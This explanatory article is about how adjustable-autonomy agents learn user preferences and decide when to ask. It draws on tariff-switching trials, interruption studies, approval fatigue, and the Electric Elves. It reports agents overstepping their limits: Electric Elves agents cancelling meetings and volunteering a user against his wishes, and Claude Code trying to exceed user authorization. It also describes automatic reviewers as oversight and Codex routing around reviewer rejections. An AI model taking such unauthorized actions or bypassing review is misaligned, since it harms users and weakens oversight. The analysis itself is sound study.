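# Learning a user's preferences from few observations in adjustable-autonomy agents

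## What is an adjustable-autonomy agent, and what must it know about its user?

An adjustable-autonomy agent is a program that acts on its user's behalf, such as by moving a meeting, ordering a meal or buying electricity. It varies, case by case or over time, how much it decides itself and how much it leaves to the user. Handing a decision from agent to user, or back again, is called a transfer of control. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011, first published in 2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe call whether and when to transfer control arguably the fundamental research problem in the field. They worked on it with the Electric Elves, a team of software office assistants that ran at their own institute.

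Household electricity gives an everyday case. A British household can change its tariff, the pricing scheme under which it pays for power, as often as it likes, but comparing tariffs is tedious. Alan, Costanza and colleagues (2015), in *Tariff Agent*, built a program to do it. A sensor on the mains cable measured each home's consumption. Every day the program forecast the next day's use, worked out what each available tariff would cost, and picked the cheapest. What happened next depended on a setting that the user chose:

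- On "suggestion-only", the program sent a text message and switched the tariff only if the user replied "Yes".
- On "semi-autonomous", it switched first and then sent a message, so that the user could still reverse the change on a website.
- On "fully autonomous", it switched and sent no notice of the change.

The researchers tried the program with ten participants for two weeks, then tried a revised version with twelve others for six weeks. They simulated the tariffs but used the participants' real electricity consumption. Each participant started with a budget, from which electricity costs were deducted, and kept the remainder as shopping vouchers. Nine of the 22 participants let the program switch tariffs for them at some point, but none chose to have it switch without notice.

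In these trials the user set the level of autonomy and could change it at any time. Alan, Costanza and colleagues (2014) call this "flexible autonomy" in an earlier paper on the first trial, *A Field Study of Human-Agent Interaction for Electricity Tariff Switching*. They contrast it with older work in which an algorithm determines when control passes to the human. The older approach demands more of the agent. For example, the agent might switch the tariff alone on Monday but ask on Tuesday because it cannot tell which tariff its user would pick that day.

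*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and argues that developers can set it separately from capability. Its five levels, from least to most autonomous, give the user the role of operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent is low on this scale if it has to consult its user before each action. An adjustable-autonomy agent moves between such levels while it is in use, so it needs some basis for deciding when to move.

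### Two reasons for handing a decision back

Scerri and colleagues report that some earlier systems gave up control when the expected benefit of asking exceeded that of acting, and others did so when uncertainty was high, when a mistake could do significant harm, or when the agent lacked the capability to decide. These conditions do not distinguish between an agent that knows what its user wants but lacks the skill to achieve it and one that has the skill but does not know what the user wants.

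Both deficits showed up in the tariff trials. Over the six weeks of the second trial, the program correctly identified the cheapest tariff 65% of the time on average. It assumed that the next day's consumption would equal the previous day's, so a batch of laundry or a few unexpected visitors made its forecast wrong. A better forecast would fix this failure, which is one of skill or of information about the world. Users could help by entering their own estimates, and 85 of the 110 they entered led to the correct tariff, although they may have done so mostly on days when their plans were clear.

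The program also lacked knowledge of what its users wanted. In the first trial, one tariff charged a flat 15 pence per kilowatt-hour, while three others charged less for the consumption that wind power covered and more for the rest. Three participants stayed on the flat tariff throughout, apparently mainly because they disliked risk. Some participants said in interviews that they knew they could save money by switching but preferred not to take the chance. Others favoured the wind tariffs because they thought them greener, and ignored suggestions to leave them even when another tariff was cheaper. A perfect forecast would not have helped either group, because the program was designed to find the lowest bill and they wanted something else as well. For this reason, Alan and colleagues removed the emphasis on wind power from the second trial.

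A few participants valued making the decision themselves for its own sake. One said she liked to be in control of what she spent. Better predictions of her choices would not necessarily have persuaded her to let an agent make them, which limits what any model of preferences can achieve.

Research on preference learning addresses the second deficit. In *Towards autonomous decision-making*, Peters and Ketter (2013) regard this deficit as the main obstacle wherever decisions lack a clear structure. Companies already leave flight pricing and credit approvals to automated rules because someone could write down what counts as a good decision. But an agent booking a holiday can search flights and hotels well and still not know whether the traveller would accept a dawn departure to save fifty euros.

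Before an agent can hand such a decision back to the user, it also has to recognize that the decision depends on the user's taste. Feng and colleagues list how to detect these decisions reliably as an open question for developers of agents at the lowest autonomy level in their scheme, where the user makes all such decisions.

### What a preference model contains

A preference model is a formal description of what a person wants that can be used to predict choices the person has not yet made. It starts with options and the attributes that distinguish them. Peters and Ketter, for example, asked American adults to choose between pairs of electricity tariffs. In one pair, the first tariff has a fixed price and entirely renewable power, costs $106 for a month's use of 1,000 kilowatt-hours, is billed at the end of the month and requires twelve months' notice to cancel. The second has a variable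 price and no renewable power, costs $101 for the same use in the first month, requires payment in advance and can be cancelled at any time.

The next ingredient is a utility function, which gives each option a number, higher for options the user prefers. *A scalable preference model for autonomous decision-making* (Peters, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2018) uses a simpler choice between renewable power at 32 cents per kilowatt-hour and non-renewable power at 28 cents. Suppose that one household's utility falls by a point for every cent and rises by six points if the power is renewable. The renewable tariff then scores −26 and the other −28, so the function predicts that this household will take the renewable one. For a household that adds only two points for renewable power, the scores are −30 and −28, so the function predicts the non-renewable tariff. A competent agent should therefore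 buy different electricity for the two households, even though they are offered the same tariffs.

An agent cannot observe these numbers directly. Peters and colleagues point out that people may be unaware of what drives their own preferences, which is a reason to infer the numbers from what people do. An observation is one piece of evidence about a user's preferences, such as an answer, a choice or a correction. A pairwise comparison is an observation of the form "this user prefers A to B". If a household picks the renewable tariff above, renewable power is apparently worth at least 4 cents per kilowatt-hour to it. If the household later refuses to pay 10 cents extra, the value lies between 4 and 10 cents. The agent can also apply this range to other pairs of tariffs, so it can expect the household to pay 4 cents more for renewable power when base prices are higher or lower.

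Real options can differ in several respects at once. The $106 and $101 tariffs differ in five, so a single choice between them can't show which differences matter to the user. Someone who takes the cheaper one may care about the five dollars, the freedom to cancel, or both.

People also contradict themselves. They click the wrong button, or choose differently when the same options appear in another setting. Most models therefore treat a choice as partly random. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*, a 2019 paper on learning from thousands of users, describes the common approach, in which the model treats each choice as a random function of hidden utilities, infers the utilities from the choices, and uses them to derive rankings and pairwise predictions. For a new pair of tariffs, the model outputs a probability, such as an 80% chance that this user will take the renewable one. The certainty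 estimate is the probability that the model assigns to its own prediction. It can be close to 50% because the user finds the two options about equally good, or because the model has too little data on this user.

The same methods apply to choices about things other than products. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) predicts whether a user would let an agent based on a language model share a given piece of personal data.

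Early accuracy is the share of a user's decisions that an agent's model of the user's preferences predicts correctly after only a few observations of that user. A learning curve plots accuracy against the number of observations, so early accuracy is the height of its left end. Two models can be equally accurate after a hundred observations but differ greatly after four.

Pooling means using other users' observations to predict this user's preferences. Complete pooling treats all users as one person, so it predicts poorly when their tastes differ. Partial pooling combines what users have in common with evidence about the individual. Many partial-pooling models use people's choices to infer segments, which are groups of users with similar preferences. If a newcomer's first choices resemble those of people who pay extra for renewable power, the model can estimate the newcomer's preferences among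 tariffs that have not yet been offered.

A model is calibrated if its stated certainty matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% certainty are correct. An adjustable-autonomy agent needs a calibrated model because it uses the model's certainty to decide whether to act or ask the user. It asks when the certainty is below a set level, called the asking threshold. With a threshold of 85%, it acts on a prediction at 90% and asks about one at 70%. If the model is overconfident and its 90% predictions are right only two times in three, the agent will act on many decisions that it should have left to the user. Calibration alone does not make a model useful. A model that answers "50%" to every question and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its coverage, the share of decisions on which the agent is certain enough to act without asking,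 is zero.

### The argument for learning from little data

Peters and Ketter argue that because human preferences are inconsistent, any model of them will be uncertain, and the agent must take that uncertainty into account. It should make high-value decisions alone only if past evidence suggests that it will be right with high probability. Otherwise it should ask the user for more information. But it cannot demand the user's attention too often, so its preference model must begin to predict accurately from limited data.

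The word "high-value" matters in the second step because picking the wrong sandwich does little damage, so an agent can reasonably choose one on weaker evidence than it would need to sign a twelve-month contract. Peters and Ketter use the term adjustable autonomy only when the threshold for involving the user can change over time. This definition is narrower than that of Scerri and colleagues but fits within it.

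Users do not always experience the third step as a loss of control. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), people whose agent varied its autonomy with the risk reported a greater sense of control, despite having less direct oversight, than people whose agent had no autonomy. A feeling of control is weaker evidence than actual control, but the finding suggests that asking more questions does not always leave the user better off.

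The conclusion depends on the assumption that the agent must ask the user a question for every observation, so that a limit on questions is also a limit on data. If the agent can learn from things the user does anyway, a limit on questions restricts its data less. Peters and Ketter draw two design requirements from their argument, both of which make the agent less reliant on questions. The model should be flexible enough to learn from several kinds of data, such as a record of the user's clicks alongside explicit criticism of the options. It should also pool data from like-minded users in a principled way, so that each person has to supply less. They built a model to meet these requirements and tested it on electricity choices.

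Both ways around the limit have difficulties. A click is easy to record but gives less information than an answer, since people click on things they end up rejecting. Pooling depends on other users resembling the new user, and on the model's ability to find them from very little data about that user.

### How the problem differs from recommendation

Peters and Ketter place their work closest to the literature on recommender systems, which online shops and film services have used for decades to predict their customers' tastes. Recommender systems and adjustable-autonomy agents both have to predict well from limited data and run fast enough for practical use. A customer can ignore a poor recommendation, but when an agent acts autonomously, it carries out a poor decision before the user hears of it, and the user may never hear of it.

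The tariff trials show how much it can matter that users are free to ignore a suggestion. In the six-week trial, the program sent 139 suggestions by text message, and users accepted 38% of them. The rest did not change anyone's tariff, whereas a program that switched without asking would have acted in all 139 cases. Some users may have missed a message, so the figure does not measure how often they disagreed. One participant described a case where she could not reject a change. She saw the notice of a coming tariff change after the nine o'clock deadline for altering it, so she put off her laundry to suit the tariff.

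For this reason Peters and Ketter want more from a preference model than a recommender usually supplies. A list of suggestions can be useful if good options tend to come near the top, but an agent that acts alone must estimate how likely its choice is to be right, so that it can return control when in doubt. Peters and Ketter also use pairwise comparisons instead of the ratings on which most recommenders rely. Two people with identical preferences may rate the same film differently. Ratings also impose a consistent order, so a user who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A cannot express this. Pairwise comparisons can record such contradictions, which the model can treat as uncertainty. Comparisons are also easier for people to make than numerical judgements, and a system can often derive them from ordinary behaviour, such as a customer looking at two tariffs and signing up for one.

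## Why can an agent not ask its user often?

A question about one pair of tariffs takes the user only a few seconds to answer, but each question also interrupts whatever the user was doing. The agent may have to stop work until an answer comes, and sometimes none comes. People who face many questions also begin to answer without reading, so the agent learns less about their preferences from each interruption.

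### Interrupted work

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, measured the effects of interruption in a controlled experiment with 50 people. Participants did tasks of about 30 seconds each, such as adding four-digit numbers, counting words in a table or filling in a registration form. From time to time a window covered the screen and gave them about 20 seconds of other work, such as choosing a title for a news summary. The window appeared about halfway through a task for half of the participants and between two tasks for the other half. Both groups did the same work.

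Participants took 3% to 27% longer over a task when the window interrupted it, not counting the time they spent in the window. Mental addition, for example, went from 31.5 to 39.1 seconds. They also made about twice as many errors as the group that saw the window between tasks, roughly two in ten tasks instead of one. The extra errors were no more common on the interrupted tasks than on the others. Bailey and Konstan suggest that participants were holding back some attention for the next interruption. If that is right, an agent that might ask at any moment can cause errors even on tasks it doesn't interrupt.

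The group that saw the window between tasks did not slow down, and reported less annoyance and a smaller rise in anxiety. Waiting a few seconds for a break between tasks therefore removes much of the harm of interrupting.

An earlier report on the same experiment, by Bailey, Konstan and Carlis (2001), opens with an automating application that needs its user's input, as an adjustable-autonomy agent does. But the interruptions in the experiment were unrelated to the tasks. A question about a holiday probably disrupts someone less if they are already planning it.

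Outside the laboratory, interruptions can last much longer. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged 2,267 hours of computer use by 27 people at one organization over two weeks. They counted a switch to the email or messaging program within 15 seconds of an alert as a response to that alert. People who responded to an email alert took nine and a half minutes on average to return to any of the programs they had left. They then took about another 15 minutes to resume the task where they had left off.

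These averages are drawn from widely varying times, and they include time that people chose to spend on other messages once they had stopped working. A yes-or-no question from an agent should usually take less time. But the participants seemed largely unaware of how long their diversions lasted, so users may underestimate how much time they lose to an agent's questions.

### Delay and silence

Iqbal and Horvitz also found that people opened their email program within 15 seconds of 41% of email alerts, and took seven and a half minutes on average after the rest. People responded immediately to 71% of instant message alerts, but took almost nine minutes to respond to the others. The log records when people opened the program, not when they replied, so senders may have waited longer.

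These delays add up when an agent needs an answer before each step. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software, originally asked for approval before every file change and every command. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this meant a user could not start a large task and walk away.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an example of how often Codex, OpenAI's equivalent agent, needs approval. Codex can act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but needs approval to go beyond it. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 crossed that boundary, and each would have stopped the agent until a person responded. The researchers call the snapshot illustrative because the ratio depends on the task and the settings.

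Users leave some questions unanswered. In the tariff trials, for example, they may have missed some of the text messages. This makes both the decision and learning harder, because silence can mean that the user objects, does not care or is out of the room. If a model counts silence as a preference for the old tariff, its estimate of that preference will partly reflect when the user checks the phone.

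### Answers given without reading

Designers of phones and web browsers faced the problem of asking users too many questions before designers of agents did. Phone systems now mostly ask for permission when an app requests a resource, such as the user's location. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* points out that this suits phones because an app requests only a few resources while it runs.

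Websites, by contrast, began asking for permission all the time. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues reported in *Shhh...be quiet!* (2021) that 74% of permission prompts in Chrome came from sites that wanted to send notifications. Users granted 10% of these requests on desktop and 21% on Android. These low rates show that the prompts usually interrupted people for nothing. They do not prove that people refused without reading, because most people may not want notifications from most websites.

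Google responded with a less conspicuous prompt for requests that the user would probably refuse. According to *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024), Chrome showed it on the 5% of sites with the lowest grant rates, to users who had denied three prompts in a row within 28 days, and to anyone who had chosen it in the settings. It lowered the average rate of denials by 30% and the average rate of grants by only 5%. The three-denial rule is a very simple preference model that needs just three observations of a user, while the rule based on sites' grant rates pools other users' answers. Harbach and colleagues later replaced these fixed rules with a machine-learning model that runs on the user's device and takes the context into account.

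Users of coding agents approve nearly every prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Either figure could reflect fatigue or good proposals, since most of the commands are routine and deserve approval. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits before it starts work, so they do not approve everything it shows them. But plans may deserve rejection more often than single commands do.

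A test with a known right answer avoids this ambiguity. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% for dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% for those shown after 50 or more prompts.

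Real users may take more care than the testers did. The testers were not working on their own projects and knew someone was evaluating them, so they may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. Anthropic also published the result in an announcement of the feature that replaces these prompts, which gives it an interest in showing that people do poorly. It does not say whether it assigned session lengths at random, so the testers who saw many prompts may have differed from those who saw few. Even so, a refusal rate of 17% early in a session suggests that many people approve by habit well before they are tired.

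Users who are tired of prompts also turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had approved in advance every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a Python program can do.

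Experienced users also tend to approve fewer actions individually. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from Anthropic's data that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over the same range, the share of steps at which users interrupt the agent rises from about 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. Another possible explanation is that people who dislike working this way stop using the product before their 750th session. Either way, an agent gets fewer answers and more corrections from experienced users. A correction takes some effort, so it is probably better evidence of what the user wants than a routine approval.

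### What careless answers do to the model

An agent that learns from its user's answers should also avoid careless ones because they provide little information. Suppose a user approves 97% of acceptable actions, which is the overall approval rate in Claude Code, and 86.4% of unacceptable ones, as the testers did. These figures come from different groups of people, so this is only an illustration. An approval is then just 1.12 times as likely for an acceptable action as for an unacceptable one. If the agent gave an action an 80% chance of being acceptable before asking, a yes should raise its estimate to only 82%. If the user approved only 10% of unacceptable actions, the same yes would raise it to 97%.

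A refusal from the careless user should still lower the estimate from 80% to 47%. But such a user rarely refuses anything, so almost all of the data is approvals, which provide little evidence.

The damage is greater if the model treats every answer as the user's true preference. Suppose that, out of 100 decisions, the user would reject ten after some thought. A user as inattentive as the testers would refuse one or two of the ten and approve the rest. The model would learn from those approvals that the user accepts actions of this kind. Its mistake would be hard to detect, because its accuracy and calibration would both look good when measured against the user's answers. The agent would then become more certain, ask less and act alone on the decisions it had misunderstood.

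Most preference models allow for some randomness in people's choices, but they can't average out careless approvals, because these all err in the same direction. Careless approvals also apparently become more common as a session goes on. The agent could give less weight to late approvals, but it would then need to ask more questions to learn the same amount, which would tire the user further. How much damage this does in practice is uncertain, because Anthropic measured the testers' answers and did not report on a model trained on them.

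Even a sincere approval may cover less than the agent assumes. Anthropic tested an automatic reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had tried to do more than its user wanted, and the reviewer let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but mistook something earlier in the session for consent. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, but had not given it permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the reviewer mistook the user's approval of a similar action for approval of the new one. An agent that has observed a user only a few times can easily generalize too far from a single approval.

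### The moment at which the agent asks

The burden of a question depends on what the user has recently experienced, as well as on what the user is doing and how many questions came before. Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, study an agent that controls a home's temperature while electricity prices change. It can ask how much money the user would have to save to accept a temperature one degree higher for an hour. A user sitting in the room can judge this fairly well, but would find it much harder in January to answer a question about a hot afternoon in July.

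Perrault and Boutilier express this idea, which they call experiential elicitation, in a formula for the typical error of an answer. Let x and y be the two situations that the user has to compare, and let d be the distance between two situations, added up over features such as temperature and time. The typical error is

error = a + b × [d(x, y) + m]

where a and b are constants and m measures how remote x and y are from anything the user has experienced. To find m, the model takes each past situation s, adds d(x, s) to d(y, s), and multiplies the sum by (1 + δ) for every hour that has passed since s. The smallest result is m. The factor δ makes old experiences count for less.

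Suppose distances are in degrees and a and b are both 0.05. If the room is at 20 degrees now, a comparison of 20 with 21 has d(x, y) = 1 and m = 1, so the typical error is 0.15. If the user has only experienced 20 degrees, a comparison of 28 with 29 has m = 8 + 9 = 17, and the typical error rises to 0.95, so the agent would learn far less from the second answer.

The burden of answering follows a similar formula, with an extra term that increases it when two situations are nearly identical and therefore harder to compare. It also has a fixed minimum, because any question disturbs the user.

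The agent can therefore gain by saving a question until the user is in a position to answer it. Perrault and Boutilier tested this on simulated users with real weather data from Austin, Texas. One version of the agent asked a question every hour. Another could ask every hour for 1,000 hours but did so only when it expected the answer to be worth more than the cost of asking. It asked about 180 questions on average, 44 of them in the first 100 hours.

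| Strategy over 1,000 simulated hours | Cost of questions | Value to the user after that cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every hour | $348 | $664 |
| Ask only when worth the cost | $58 | $892 |

Asking every hour controlled the temperature slightly better, but not by enough to justify the cost of the extra questions. The selective agent's questions cost 32 cents each, compared with 35 cents for the hourly agent's, so it saved money mainly by skipping questions that would have taught it little. In a longer simulation, the season changed from winter to summer and back. The selective agent asked more when summer came, but not when winter returned, because it had already learned the user's winter preferences.

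The dollar figures depend on costs that Perrault and Boutilier chose. Their simulated users answer the thousandth question as carefully as the first if the circumstances are the same. Real users might stop reading, which would make the hourly questions less useful, so the simulation probably understates the advantage of asking selectively.

Some browsers apply a simple version of the same idea. Firefox lets a website ask for permission to send notifications only within five seconds of the user doing something on the page (Harbach, 2024), on the assumption that a request made then is more likely to relate to something the user wants.

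### How many questions the evidence allows

Coding agents have largely stopped asking users to approve each action. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The reviewer blocks actions that look destructive or go beyond what the user authorized, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In a snapshot from OpenAI, a separate agent reviewed the 720 actions that would have needed approval. It rejected seven, and Codex found another way to continue after four rejections, so only three questions reached the user.

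These reviewers address a different problem from preference learning. They can judge that deleting a shared database is dangerous without knowing much about the user, but they would need to know more to predict whether the user would accept a dawn departure to save fifty euros. Because they handle routine safety questions, the user has more attention left for questions of taste.

Some users want to be asked, at least about some things. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses the automatic reviewer for all of his own coding because he does not want to click "approve" all the time. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, he switches back and checks each review himself. He is one person in a company's promotional material, but his behavior fits the earlier finding, cited in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, that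 users of voice assistants want control and dislike excessive prompts. An agent with a strict quota of questions would serve this engineer badly if it used them up on his own code.

Combining questions can also help. A plan lets the user judge many steps at once, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people examine plans. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes another option, in which the user approves a type of action for the rest of the session. That type may be too broad, as it was for the users who approved every "python" command.

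The evidence suggests that 50 prompts in a session is far too many if the agent relies on the answers, because by then the testers were refusing only one dangerous command in twenty. Asking fewer questions would not be enough by itself, since they refused only about one in six near the start. The evidence does not establish a limit that suits every user, but a more defensible one is a few questions per session, asked at a break in the user's work and only about plans or decisions that the user has a reason to think about. The selective agent in Perrault and Boutilier's simulation asked less often than that, about once every five and a half hours on average. At such rates, an agent will have only a handful of answers to guide many of its early decisions for a new user.

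## Why does it matter how accurate the agent is after a few observations?

Whether a handful of answers is enough depends on the asking threshold, which follows from what a question costs and what a mistake costs.

### Deriving the asking threshold

Let c be the cost of asking the user a question, L the loss from a wrong action, and p the probability that the agent's preferred action is the one the user wants. If the agent asks, it pays c and then does the right thing. If it acts without asking, it loses nothing when it is right and L when it is wrong, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. Acting is better when

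(1 − p)L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L.

Suppose a question takes 2 minutes of the user's time and a mistake takes 20, though any other unit would work. The threshold is then 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. It drops to 0.5 for a lunch order where a mistake takes only 4 minutes, and rises to 0.99 for a cancelled meeting where a mistake takes 200.

This is a special case of a rule that Horvitz published in 1999 in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. He applied it to LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, and then went ahead, asked first or did nothing. Each option has one utility if the user wants the help and another if the user does not, and the program picks the option with the highest expected utility. If acting has a utility of 0 when the help is wanted and −L when it is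 not, and asking has a utility of −c in both cases, then acting is better than asking when the probability that the user wants the help is above 1 − c/L.

The option of doing nothing adds a second threshold. Suppose a user who wants help and doesn't get it loses M. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of pM, so asking is better when p exceeds c/M. With c = 2, L = 20 and M = 10, the program should do nothing when p is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 90%, and act when it is above 90%.

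These costs change with the user's circumstances. Horvitz points out that unwanted help does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold for giving it. A user in a hurry loses more when help does not come, which lowers the threshold. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

The derivation assumes that the user answers, and answers correctly. If only a share q of the answers are correct, the expected loss from asking rises to c + (1 − q)L and the threshold falls to q − c/L. With 95% correct answers, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.85, so the agent should ask less often.

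Unanswered questions have a similar effect. If the user ignores a share s of the questions, the agent still incurs c for each of those and has to rely on its own prediction anyway. The threshold becomes 1 − c/[(1 − s)L]. If the user ignores half of the questions, this is 0.8, which allows the agent to be wrong in one decision out of five, compared with one in ten before. Early accuracy therefore matters more with an inattentive user, because the agent has to rely on its own predictions more often.

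Scerri and colleagues criticize Horvitz's approach for leaving out the possibility that the user doesn't answer in time. LookOut did handle silence: it waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want the help, then apologized and disappeared. This does little harm when the user can still open the calendar by hand, but it would not work if other people were waiting for the decision.

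### Two models with the same final accuracy

Consider an agent that makes 15 kinds of decision for its user. It learns each kind separately and keeps asking the user until it reaches 90% accuracy on that kind. One preference model gets there after 4 answers per kind and another after 12, so the agent will ask 60 questions with the first model and 180 with the second. At three questions a day, that takes 20 days or 60. A test that measured only the models' final accuracy could miss this difference.

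How much the difference matters depends on how often a decision comes up.

| Times the decision comes up | Faster model (4 answers) | Slower model (12 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | asks 4, acts alone 1 | asks 5, acts alone 0 |
| 10 | asks 4, acts alone 6 | asks 10, acts alone 0 |
| 20 | asks 4, acts alone 16 | asks 12, acts alone 8 |
| 250 | asks 4, acts alone 246 | asks 12, acts alone 238 |

Someone who orders lunch every working day makes that decision about 250 times a year and would hardly notice eight extra questions. But when a household chooses an electricity tariff once a year, an agent with the faster model asks for four years and chooses alone in the fifth. With the slower model, it is still asking in the twelfth year, by which time the household has probably moved, changed size or faced a new set of tariffs. The slower model never becomes useful for this decision, however accurate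 it would eventually be. Even four years is a long wait, so an agent for rare decisions needs evidence from other sources, such as related decisions or other people.

The number of questions exaggerates the faster model's advantage. At exactly 90% accuracy, acting has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, the same as asking a question, so the agent gains by acting only when its accuracy is above that threshold. Suppose both models are right 95% of the time once the agent starts acting, which makes the expected loss 1 per action. Over 20 decisions, the total expected loss is 4 × 2 + 16 × 1 = 24 with the faster model and 12 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 32 with the slower one, compared with 40 for an agent that always asks. With the faster model, the agent asks two-thirds fewer questions, but its total expected loss is only a quarter lower.

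However, this calculation penalizes every question equally. Scerri and colleagues point out that a user who is handed many decisions is less likely to answer any one of them promptly. An agent that learns slowly has more questions outstanding, so it may also wait longer for each answer.

### What an answer is worth later

So far the threshold treats each decision as if it were the last. But an answer also improves later decisions of the same kind. Suppose that n of them remain, that the agent will make them all alone, and that an answer now would raise its accuracy on each by Δ. The answer then saves nΔL in later mistakes, and the threshold for acting now rises to

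1 − c/L + nΔ.

If an agent is 92% certain, with c = 2 and L = 20 as before, acting has an expected loss of 1.6. This is less than c, so the one-step rule favours acting. If an answer would also raise the agent's accuracy from 92% to 93%, it would save 0.2 on each later decision. With one later decision left, the answer is worth 1.8 in total and the agent should still act. With five left, it is worth 2.6 and the agent should ask.

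The agent should therefore ask more at first than the one-step rule suggests, and stop as each answer improves its accuracy less. If another answer would raise accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, the threshold with 20 decisions left is just 0.92. The selective heating agent in Perrault and Boutilier's simulation followed this pattern.

A model that learns slowly is easier to justify when decisions are frequent, because the answers to its early questions improve many later decisions. A yearly tariff choice gives the agent few answers and few later decisions in which to use them. The formula also leaves out a drawback of asking early, which is that the questions come in the user's first days with the agent, before it has done much in return.

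The formula assumes that the agent learns nothing when it acts. If the user notices and corrects its mistakes, the agent also learns by acting, so the extra value of asking is smaller.

### The Electric Elves

The Electric Elves show what can go wrong when an agent relies on rules learned from too few answers. They were office assistants for a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, and ten people used them heavily between June and December 2000. Each user had an agent named Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations, ordered lunch and tracked its user's location. According to *Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective on the project, the team set out to study coordination among software agents and had not expected adjustable autonomy to become a research problem.

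The first version of Friday learned its user's preferences from examples. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen features of the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. C4.5, a standard learning algorithm, turned these answers into two decision trees, or branching series of tests. One tree chose an action, and the other determined whether Friday should take it or ask the user.

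Initial tests were promising. But when the second tree called for a question, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues stood in the meeting room without any news. The researchers added a time-out. If the user did not reply within five minutes, Friday took the action that the first tree recommended. They then ran the system around the clock, and Scerri and colleagues report four failures:

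- Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the director of his division because it had generalized too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when a time-out forced it to act on a wrong choice.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation that he was unwilling to give. This failure had both causes. As Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues (2002), in *Electric Elves*, explain, C4.5 had formed a wrong rule from a few examples. The agent did ask first, but followed the rule when no answer came.
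- An agent delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It applied its rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.

A model that was more accurate after a few observations might have prevented the two failures that involved over-generalizing. It might also have helped in Pynadath's case, since the time-out did harm only because the agent's own choice was wrong. It would not have prevented the 50 delays, because avoiding them required the agent to plan ahead. The researchers singled out these cases as dramatic, so the cases do not show how often the agents made mistakes.

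The time-out was especially risky because it made Friday rely on its own judgement in situations where it had learned to ask. The trees also didn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. Cancelling a meeting with a director should require much more certainty than delaying it by five minutes. Scerri and colleagues think C4.5 might eventually have learned to weigh such harms, but only from a very large amount of data.

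### Planning for silence

The second version used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions made under uncertainty. The model consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action will lead to each state, and the rewards and penalties that result. An algorithm works out the best action for every state, taking later consequences into account. For each meeting, Friday's model had 2,800 states, which described things such as the user's location and the time until the meeting. Friday could ask its user, wait, delay the meeting, cancel it, or tell the others whether its user would attend.

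Friday could now take a decision back after handing it over. Let P(t) describe how likely the user is to answer at time t, Q_U and Q_A the expected quality of the user's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) the cost of keeping others waiting until then. If the agent asks and takes control back at time T, its expected utility is

∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_U − W(t)] dt + [Q_A − W(T)] ∫_T^∞ P(t) dt.

The first part covers cases where the user answers in time, and the second covers cases where the agent has to decide. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took five minutes on average to answer at their computers, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. For a small meeting with the user in the office, they calculated a utility of 14.8 for acting at once, −277 for waiting indefinitely, and 41.9 for asking first and then acting. For a large meeting where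 an absent user had only a passive role, asking first was no better than acting at once.

The same analysis explains why the five-minute time-out works well when the agent's decisions are about as good as the user's, but very badly when the user's are ten times better. An agent whose model is still poor therefore needs another way to handle a user's silence. Friday could delay the meeting to give its user more time. In one policy that Chalupsky and colleagues describe, Friday asked the user five minutes before the meeting, waited at the start time, and delayed the meeting by 15 minutes if the user still hadn't arrived five minutes later. Repeated delays carried a larger penalty, and the model ruled out a fourth, which prevented another series of 50 delays.

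As the researchers raised the model's penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, the number of states in which Friday asked its user rose at first and then fell. When the penalty was low, Friday could safely act alone. When it was very high, Friday could not risk a slow answer, so it acted alone even though its decisions were poor. An urgent decision can therefore force an agent to rely on its model before it has had time to learn.

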